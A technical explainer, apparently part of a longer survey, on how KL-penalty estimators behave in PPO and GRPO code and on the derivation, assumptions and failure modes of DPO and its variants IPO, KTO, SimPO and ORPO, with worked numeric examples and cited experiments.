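If training converges, the merged objective gives the ordinary tilted policy with a penalty weight of αβ. Its exact solution at each update is proportional to π_ref^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β). At convergence, the new policy equals π_t, and solving for it gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(A/(αβ)). This is the ordinary tilted policy because the advantage differs from the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values that He and colleagues used in their ablations, the long-run penalty weight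 is 0.005, relative to advantages that they normalise within each batch.

The method therefore pulls the model weakly towards the reference model and strongly limits each update. Removing the pull entirely, by setting α = 0, made the answers needlessly long, and 8% of them had no end marker. The limit on each update may well be the useful part. Dual-PPO did slightly better when it also kept PPO's clipping, winning 90.4% of comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clipping was excluding the best answers. He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward than its rivals for a given divergence, but they measure DAR's divergence from the moving blend and not from the reference model alone, so the comparison does not show how far each method moved from the reference model.

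## Does the code penalise the divergence that the formula names?

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. In their formulas, both penalise the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). But training code has to estimate this divergence from sampled answers, and an estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. GRPO's default code reduces something closer to the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

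### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible answers of just 20 tokens. Training code instead estimates it using answers sampled from π.

The code usually makes an estimate at each token and adds these up over the answer. Let w = π_ref(y_t|s_t)/π(y_t|s_t) for the sampled token. The three common estimators go back to a blog post, Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*:

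k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)²/2

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition, so its average equals the true KL divergence. But it is negative whenever the reference model favours the token more than π does. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimator is very noisy and can even give a negative total, although a true KL divergence is never negative. k2 is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the true value. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero under π, so k3 has the same average as k1, and it is never negative.

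Suppose a model must choose between the tokens "yes" and "no".

| | "yes" | "no" | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Probability under π_ref | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

On average, k1 and k3 both match the true KL of 0.368. k3 is less noisy than k1 when the two models are close, but not in this example. If π gave the tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the true KL would be 0.0050. A single sample of k1 would be either 0.095 or −0.105, while one of k3 would be either 0.0044 or 0.0058.

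### Why a correct value can have a wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. A change in the model's weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways: it changes the value of k at each token, and it changes how often π samples each token. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E(k) = E(∇k) + E(k ∇log π)

If k is in the loss, the software differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, which gives only the first term. If k is in the reward, the policy gradient treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π, which gives only the second term. Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator.

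For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The second term is therefore the whole gradient. So k1 is correct in the reward, where PPO puts it, but in the loss it adds noise and no penalty on average.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that for k3, the first term is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which the paper calls "reverse". The derivative of k3 is (1 − w)∇log π. The ∇log π part averages to zero over π's samples. The −w∇log π part has the same average over those samples as −∇log π has over π_ref's samples, which is the forward-KL gradient. The second term, which k3 gives when used in the reward, is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

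The gradient of k2 is the log-ratio times ∇log π, the same gradient that k1 gives when used in the reward. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

The table below gives the expected gradients with respect to the log-odds of "yes" in the "yes" and "no" example. A positive number means that reducing the penalty moves "yes" back towards 0.5.

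| Configuration | Expected gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Correct |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 | Correct |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | No pull on average |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Pulls towards the reference along the forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Pushes away from the reference |

k3 in the reward has the wrong sign because k3 is largest for "no", the token that π underuses. The penalty makes sampling "no" costly, so the policy uses it even less, and k3 for that token grows further.

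Tang and Munos argue that k3 restrains the policy in the loss only by accident. Multiplying the extra term w − 1 by any constant leaves the average value of k3 correct but multiplies the gradient in the loss by the same constant. Removing the term therefore removes the penalty, though a developer monitoring the estimated KL would see the same average. Tang and Munos trace the practice of differentiating KL estimates to the published pseudocode for GRPO and to open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct.

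### What the GRPO default optimises

Penalising the forward KL leads to a different optimum from the tilted policy. Tang and Munos give it as βπ_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For the earlier example with answers A, B and C, and supposing that each answer is a single token, the two penalties give these policies:

| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
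| 0.5 | Reverse KL | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | Forward KL | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

At β = 0.5 the forward KL lets the policy move further towards the best answer, C, than the reverse KL does. At β = 0.1 the forward KL restricts the policy more, because it grows without limit as the probability of A or B approaches zero. The same β therefore restricts the policy by different amounts under the two penalties.

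Longer answers add a second discrepancy. Suppose both models give an opening word the same probability, but their continuations after that word diverge by 3 nats on average. With k1 in the reward, the policy gradient discourages the word, because the penalties on later tokens lower the later reward. A penalty in the loss depends only on the two probabilities of the word itself, which are equal, so it has no effect on that choice. Tang and Munos therefore describe token-level losses as giving a partial gradient at best. The k3 loss has a further mismatch, because it follows the forward KL at each token but over texts sampled from π, whereas the forward KL between whole answers would use texts sampled from π_ref.

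In their experiments, these errors mattered only when the two models were far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and putting k3 in the loss gave about as much reward at a given divergence as using the correct token-level gradient. They suggest that the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL alone. Putting k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily and the gradient for whole answers reduced it even faster.

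### Comparing the four configurations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They used RLOO, with five sampled answers per problem, to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems. They rewarded correct final answers and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on out-of-domain tasks, which were college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

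The results largely match the gradients:

- With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.
- With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, but at 0.05 it performed much like a model with no penalty, as the zero gradient predicts.
- With k3 in the loss, training was stable.
- With k1 in the reward, training was also stable, and the final models were the most accurate.

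For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6.2% on the mathematics tests and 19.1% on the science tests. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. These are relative gains, so 6.2% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 53%. It is unclear why Qwen gained more on the science tests, which were out of domain, while Llama gained more on the mathematics tests, which were in domain.

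Another experiment put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms and so restores the correct gradient. Qwen models trained this way at β = 0.1 beat those with k3 in the loss alone, and they did best of all on the science questions. This suggests that the problem is how code usually applies k3, not k3 itself.

However, some of k1's lead may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its form. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two stable configurations, and both did better at lower β. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model with no penalty did best. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and saw little difference, though with a much smaller β. Shah and colleagues also measured the forward KL and the entropy of their models, but neither measure accounted for the gap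 in accuracy.

### Training on stale answers

All these gradients assume that the current policy generated the answers. Large training runs are often asynchronous, with some machines generating answers from an older copy of the model while others update it. According to PyTorch's documentation of its k3 token estimate, k3 is still non-negative when the tokens come from any other source, but it no longer estimates either KL divergence. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four configurations has the correct gradient in this setting.

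The ranking still held. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO and β = 0.005 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final model on every test. The penalty therefore had a clear benefit here, unlike in the code test, where the answers were fresh.

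### The case for k2 and top-k estimates

Shah and colleagues left out k2, although it has the right gradient in the loss. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. These models have no convenient token-by-token probabilities, so the researchers estimate the log-ratio for the whole answer at once. k3 can then become very large, because it contains an exponential. If log w for the answer is 10, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000. When they trained a model on Sudoku, training collapsed with k1, stalled with k3 and improved steadily with k2. The collapse with k1 is consistent with its zero gradient in the loss. The failure of k3 is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, where code applies it to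 single tokens.

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) instead try to reduce the noise. A model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the sampled one. Summing over the whole vocabulary would give the exact divergence at each position, but it would take a lot of memory. Their top-k estimator sums exactly over the k most probable tokens and samples one more token to represent the rest. A correction term keeps both the value and the gradient unbiased.

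They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving-average reference. With k3 in the loss, the model averaged 34.8% over seven datasets. With a top-k estimate of the forward KL and k = 32, it averaged 42.3%. Both penalties have the same expected gradient, so the improvement presumably comes from lower noise. A top-k estimate of the reverse KL reached only 36.4%, which fits poorly with the idea that k3's main fault is having the forward KL's gradient. Adding a term that moves probability from the top tokens to the rest raised the reverse version to 42.5%.

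Zhang and Ba also disagree with Shah and colleagues about where to apply the penalty. They accept that a penalty on whole answers matches the stated objective, but recommend a token-level penalty in the loss for reasoning tasks, because otherwise each token in a long answer is penalised for everything after it. Their evidence for this is weak, because they compare GRPO with WARP, which penalises whole answers but is also a different training method. GRPO scored 31.2% and WARP 10.6%, but the gap may have other causes.

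### When the penalty meets GRPO's normalisation

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more directly conflicting result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. When they put the KL penalty in the reward, the position that worked best for Shah and colleagues, training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. This is probably because they used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which do not.

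If all five answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero without a penalty. With the penalty in the reward, the rewards differ only by their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to about 1, however small β is. More generally, the division makes the penalty's strength vary from prompt to prompt.

Yao and colleagues avoid this by computing GRPO's advantage from the correctness rewards alone, then subtracting β times the sum of k1 over the current and later tokens. The sum includes the penalty for later divergence, which a token-level loss omits. They measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct. With a 30-billion-parameter model, their method scored 45.2% on the 2025 AIME problems, against 22.0% for a penalty in the loss and 27.5% for no penalty. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty in the loss scored higher than their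 method, at 50.9% against 42.2%.

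## How does DPO learn from preference pairs without a reward model?

DPO has the same target policy as PPO, which is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses. DPO trains the model by minimising an ordinary loss over a fixed set of preference pairs, without sampling or a separate reward network.

### From the tilted policy to a loss

The tilted policy gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula in the other direction, to find the reward for which a known policy is best. It starts as

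π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π_tilt(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_tilt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

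r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_tilt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_tilt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

Answers A and C from the earlier example, with rewards 1 and 2, show the cancellation. At β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies A's probability by 0.92 and C's by 2.50. The logarithms of these factors are −0.08 and 0.92. Each is lower than the corresponding reward by log Z, which is 1.08, so they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

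Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a labeller's choice in terms of π_tilt and π_ref alone. Nobody knows π_tilt, so DPO puts the model being trained, π, in its place and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

L_DPO = −E(log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))))

This is the loss for training a reward model, with a log-ratio where the reward model's score used to be. That log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the implicit reward:

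r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

DPO does fit a reward function, but computes it from the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can take this form after a harmless shift that depends only on the prompt, provided that π_ref gives every answer some probability.

### A worked example

Suppose that training has changed the log-probabilities of two answers as follows, with β = 0.1.

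| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under π_ref | −42 | −45 |
| Log-probability under π | −40 | −50 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Before training, π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Once the margin between them reaches 0.7, the model's implied probability that a labeller picks the preferred answer is σ(0.7), or 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, or 0.40.

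The policy has changed far more than the loss suggests. The preferred answer was 20 times as likely as the rejected one and is now about 22,000 times as likely. Because β is so small, this 1,100-fold increase in the odds corresponds to only a two-in-three chance that a labeller would choose the preferred answer.

The loss depends only on the gap of 7 nats between the two log-ratios. It would also be 0.40 if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen to −45 and that of the rejected answer to −55. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely.

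For each preference pair, DPO needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and then remove the model from memory. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* says this halves peak memory use compared with running both models side by side.

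### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference terms are constants, so the gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E(σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)))

The last bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term weights the pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and in the worked example the weight has fallen to 0.33. If the margin had been −0.7, with the rejected answer ahead, the weight would have risen to 0.67. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get more weight, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin get very little.

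Rafailov and colleagues tested what the weight contributes by comparing DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's without the weight. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability can fall without limit, so an unweighted loss keeps pushing the rejected answer's log-probability down long after the model has stopped learning anything useful from the pair.

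β also restrains the policy through this weight, because a larger β makes the gradient fade after a smaller change in the policy. The weight drops to 0.05 when the margin reaches about 2.9, which requires the log-ratios to be 29 nats apart at β = 0.1 but only 6 nats apart at β = 0.5.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the implicit reward compares the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, not the policy's probabilities alone. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the policy can rank the pair correctly by DPO's standard and still give the rejected answer more often.

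### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and the KL-penalised objective have the same optimum, but it relies on three assumptions about the preferences, the model and the data.

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues give an exact test of this assumption: for any three answers, the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first must sum to zero. Suppose labellers prefer the first to the second 73% of the time and the second to the third 73% of the time, which are log-odds of 1 each. Under Bradley-Terry, they must then prefer the first to the third 88% of the time. If the true figure is also 73%, no reward function fits exactly, even though the ranking is consistent. With equal data on the three pairs, the best fit predicts 66%, 66% and 80%. A larger network can't improve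 on this, because the error comes from giving each answer a single score.

This first assumption matters less than it might seem for the choice between DPO and PPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods share an optimum even when Bradley-Terry fails, as long as the reward model is the best finite Bradley-Terry fit to the same data. When the assumption fails under that condition, the optimum is wrong for both methods.

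The second assumption is that the model is flexible enough to represent the tilted policy. If it isn't, the two routes can produce different policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when a model cannot express the true reward as an implicit reward, DPO fits the nearest one it can express, where "nearest" depends on how often the data compare each pair of answers. In the paper's example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

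If nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ because labellers usually prefer the first. At β = 1 it settles near θ = 1, where the best answer's probability has dropped from 0.33 to 0.09 and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.85. Maximising the penalised reward directly with the same one-parameter policy would lower θ and raise the average reward to about 2.4. Label noise doesn't cause this reversal, which occurs even with unlimited data from a true Bradley-Terry model. A language model has billions of parameters, so the example shows only that such reversals can happen. But a language model also has far more possible answers than parameters, and Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO, a version with extra variables to absorb the mismatch, agreed better with held-out human preferences than DPO did.

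Finally, the data must cover the answers that the policy might give. If the pairs compare only A with C, the loss fixes the ratio between those two but does not constrain B's probability. The tilted policy at β = 1, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13 for A, B and C, minimises the loss, but so does a policy with 0.064, 0.923 and 0.013, because A is still about five times as likely as C. Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many solutions. In practice, B's probability is unlikely to rise that far because training starts from the reference model, but nothing in the loss prevents it.

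Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting the preference pairs from the reference model. When the pairs come from another model, the researchers first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference, which narrows the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the pairs.

### What β does not control

The two policies in the coverage example have the same DPO loss at the same β, but one is 0.04 nats from the reference model and the other is 1.03 nats away. PPO would penalize the second policy more, because its penalty is averaged over answers sampled from the current policy, and most of the second policy's answers would be B. DPO never samples from the policy, and its loss contains log-ratios only for the recorded answers, so it neither measures nor limits KL(π‖π_ref).

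Descriptions of DPO often blur the difference between the exact optimum and the result of training. Lambert writes that β sets the KL distance explicitly and that DPO steps to the solution for that β. This holds for the exact optimum under the assumptions above, but a training run may stop well short of that optimum or go somewhere else. Even at the optimum, β sets the weight of the KL penalty, and the resulting distance also depends on the rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) is more careful and states that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation.

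A developer has to generate answers to estimate the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues did this with film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained models at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and every 100 steps they sampled answers and measured reward and KL divergence. DPO got more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. So varying β can work well, provided that someone checks the result. They usually set β to 0.1 but used 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

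### IPO and near-certain preferences

Azar and colleagues found a case in which β has no effect on DPO's optimum. If labellers always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce that probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. An infinite difference outweighs any KL penalty, so the tilted policy gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of β.

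Labellers are seldom unanimous, but preference data often make them look so, because a pair with only one judgement records a preference of 100% or 0%. If 80% of labellers would choose the first of two answers, and the reference model gives both equal probability, the tilted policy at β = 1 gives the first answer 80% of the time. With only one judgement on the pair, however, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.40 at a margin of 0.7 to 0.05 at a margin of 3, and never reaches a minimum. The margin stops growing only if training ends early or other pairs pull the shared weights in a different direction.

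In principle, a reward model trained on the same data has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise reward models and underfit them, which keeps the scores finite and allows the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

They trace the trouble to the log-odds. In their general objective, the policy maximises the average of some increasing function of the preference probability p, minus β times the KL divergence. Choosing log(p/(1 − p)) as the function gives the same optimum as DPO when Bradley-Terry holds. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 0.41, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, and the value at p = 1 is infinite. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses p itself, which can never exceed 1. The resulting loss is a squared error:

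L_IPO = E((h − 1/(2β))²)

h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5 nats. In the worked example h is already 7, so IPO would reduce h, while DPO would continue to increase it. The next table gives the optimal probability of the preferred answer when the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and labellers always prefer the same one.

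| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |

Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training small policies over three answers, with one recorded preference for each pair. DPO converged on the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They ran no experiments on language models, where shared weights and short training runs may hide much of the difference.

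*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that IPO's target, a constant margin over the reference model's log-ratio, may be too small to correct a bad starting point. If the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −42, raising the log-ratio by 5 nats still leaves the rejected answer about 20 times as likely. IPO also doesn't restore a true KL penalty. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, the DPO and IPO losses both control the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how close either probability stays to the reference.

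### KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Other variants change the data that training needs, or drop the reference model.

| Method | Data | Keeps a reference model? | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Squared error with a fixed target |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Yes | Compares each answer with a shared baseline |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Uses average log-probability per token, with a target margin |
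| ORPO | Pairs | No | Adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning |

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) comes from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, which is cheaper than a comparison but useless to DPO. With z for the reference point, KTO's loss is

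λ_D (1 − σ(r̂(x, y) − βz)) for a good answer

λ_U (1 − σ(βz − r̂(x, y))) for a bad answer

The weights λ_D and λ_U are normally 1, and developers can raise one when good or bad examples are scarce. In theory z is KL(π‖π_ref), but sampling from the policy would be slow. The code instead matches each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same small batch, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased, and because no gradient passes through it, it acts as a moving baseline rather than a KL penalty. If training raises the probability of answers in general, z rises too and the good answer gains little.

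DPO gives the most weight to the pairs it ranks most wrongly, but KTO's gradient shrinks when the implicit reward is very high or very low. KTO therefore learns little from an answer labeled good if its implicit reward is very low. This reduces the harm from mislabeled examples, but it also limits learning from correctly labeled examples that are hard.

In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, although it used the same preference data split into separate good and bad answers. The largest gap was on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO, 40.0% after DPO and 39.0% before either. DPO barely improved on the starting model, so a weak DPO run may explain part of the gap. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer per prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best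 in every setting.

Simple preference optimisation, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, removes the reference model from the loss. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss is

L_SimPO = −E(log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ))

The score is now the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. If both answers in the worked example had 20 tokens, their averages would be −2.0 and −2.5. With β = 10, which *SimPO* found to work better in some settings, the scores differ by 5. Subtracting a margin of 3 leaves 2, which gives a loss of 0.13.

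*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the motive for this change: a higher score should mean that the model is more likely to produce the answer, which DPO's implicit reward doesn't guarantee. Dividing by length guarantees this only for answers of equal length. A 20-token answer with a total log-probability of −40 (−2 per token) outscores a 10-token answer with −30 (−3 per token), though the model is far less likely to produce it. Dividing by length also removes the advantage that short answers would have if the score were a sum over tokens.

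Without π_ref, β no longer sets the penalty for diverging from a reference model and only scales the scores. If the policy stays near its starting point, it does so because of the learning rate and the length of training. The memory saving is also a weaker advantage than it seems, since *SimPO* acknowledges that DPO can match it by running the reference model separately.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning in one stage. Its loss, as Raheja and Pochhi set it out, is the SFT loss on the preferred answer plus λ times a term that compares the odds of the two answers, where a probability p has odds p/(1 − p). The SFT term directly raises the preferred answer's probability, which neither DPO nor SimPO does. A developer can therefore start from a pretrained model, without first training an SFT model to serve as a reference.

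The KTO experiments offer a limited comparison of training with and without a reference model. ORPO scored 36.5% on GSM8K, below its starting model, but beat DPO by 47.5% to 44.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference model from KTO by treating it as uniform over all answers, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 47.5%. That was still above DPO's score, but KTO without a reference model was more sensitive to the choice of λ_D.

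## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

As the worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely. If training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability from −42 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −45 to −55, the loss falls as much as if the two log-probabilities had moved to −40 and −50. But the preferred answer becomes about 20 times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely.

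*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must become more likely. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example if they mean the opposite.

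One argument implies that some fall in the preferred answers' likelihood is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO starts, so its own answers become similar to them. If the match were exact, the average log-ratio over preferred answers would be −KL(π_ref‖π). *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts this identity from earlier work. A KL divergence is never negative, so any departure from the reference model would lower the average. But the argument does not determine how far the likelihood falls or which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not been fine-tuned this way.

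### Why similar answers fall together

All answers share the same weights, so an update that lowers the rejected answer also affects the preferred one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out by how much. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

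preferred answer: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

rejected answer: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The dot product g_w·g_l is large when the same change in the weights makes both answers more likely. Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4 and ‖g_l‖² is 9. With a dot product of 2, the preferred answer gains 2 and the rejected one loses 7. With a dot product of 5, the preferred answer loses 1 and the rejected one loses 4. The margin grows in both cases. If the preferred answer has the larger gradient, both answers can become more likely, which is a problem when the aim is to stop the model from giving the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, and that the dot product grows as the two answers share more tokens.

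As Yuan and colleagues recount, Pal and colleagues had already linked the fall to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few edits would turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues found a better predictor inside the model. At each position the network computes a hidden vector, from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. Writing H_w and H_l for the sums of these vectors over each answer, they define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

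CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The CHES score takes the expression for the change in the preferred answer's likelihood, reverses its sign and replaces the gradients with hidden vectors, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The likelihood of the preferred answers fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance did not predict the falls.

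### Where the lost probability goes

Each of Razin and colleagues' simplest experiments used one-token answers and a single prompt containing a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place, so the change was harmless.

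The difference comes from how a model scores tokens. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", and subtracting the two token vectors largely cancels the negative meaning they share. In the invented example below, the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and training adds this to the hidden vector.

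| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0.85 | −1 | 0.24 |
| Never | (3, 0) | 0.10 | −3 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0.05 | +3 | 0.76 |

"No" has pulled further ahead of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has overtaken both.

Another effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls squeezing, moves probability to tokens that were already likely. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The two middle tokens have become less likely although training did not push them down directly. If training pushes down the most likely token instead, the other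 three all gain probability, so squeezing is worst when the rejected token was already improbable.

When the preferred and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, the upward push on the preferred token cancels these shifts. Once the two answers diverge, only the downward push acts on the rest of the rejected answer, and this push can also affect the preferred answer because both answers depend on the same weights.

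### Training that made refusals rarer

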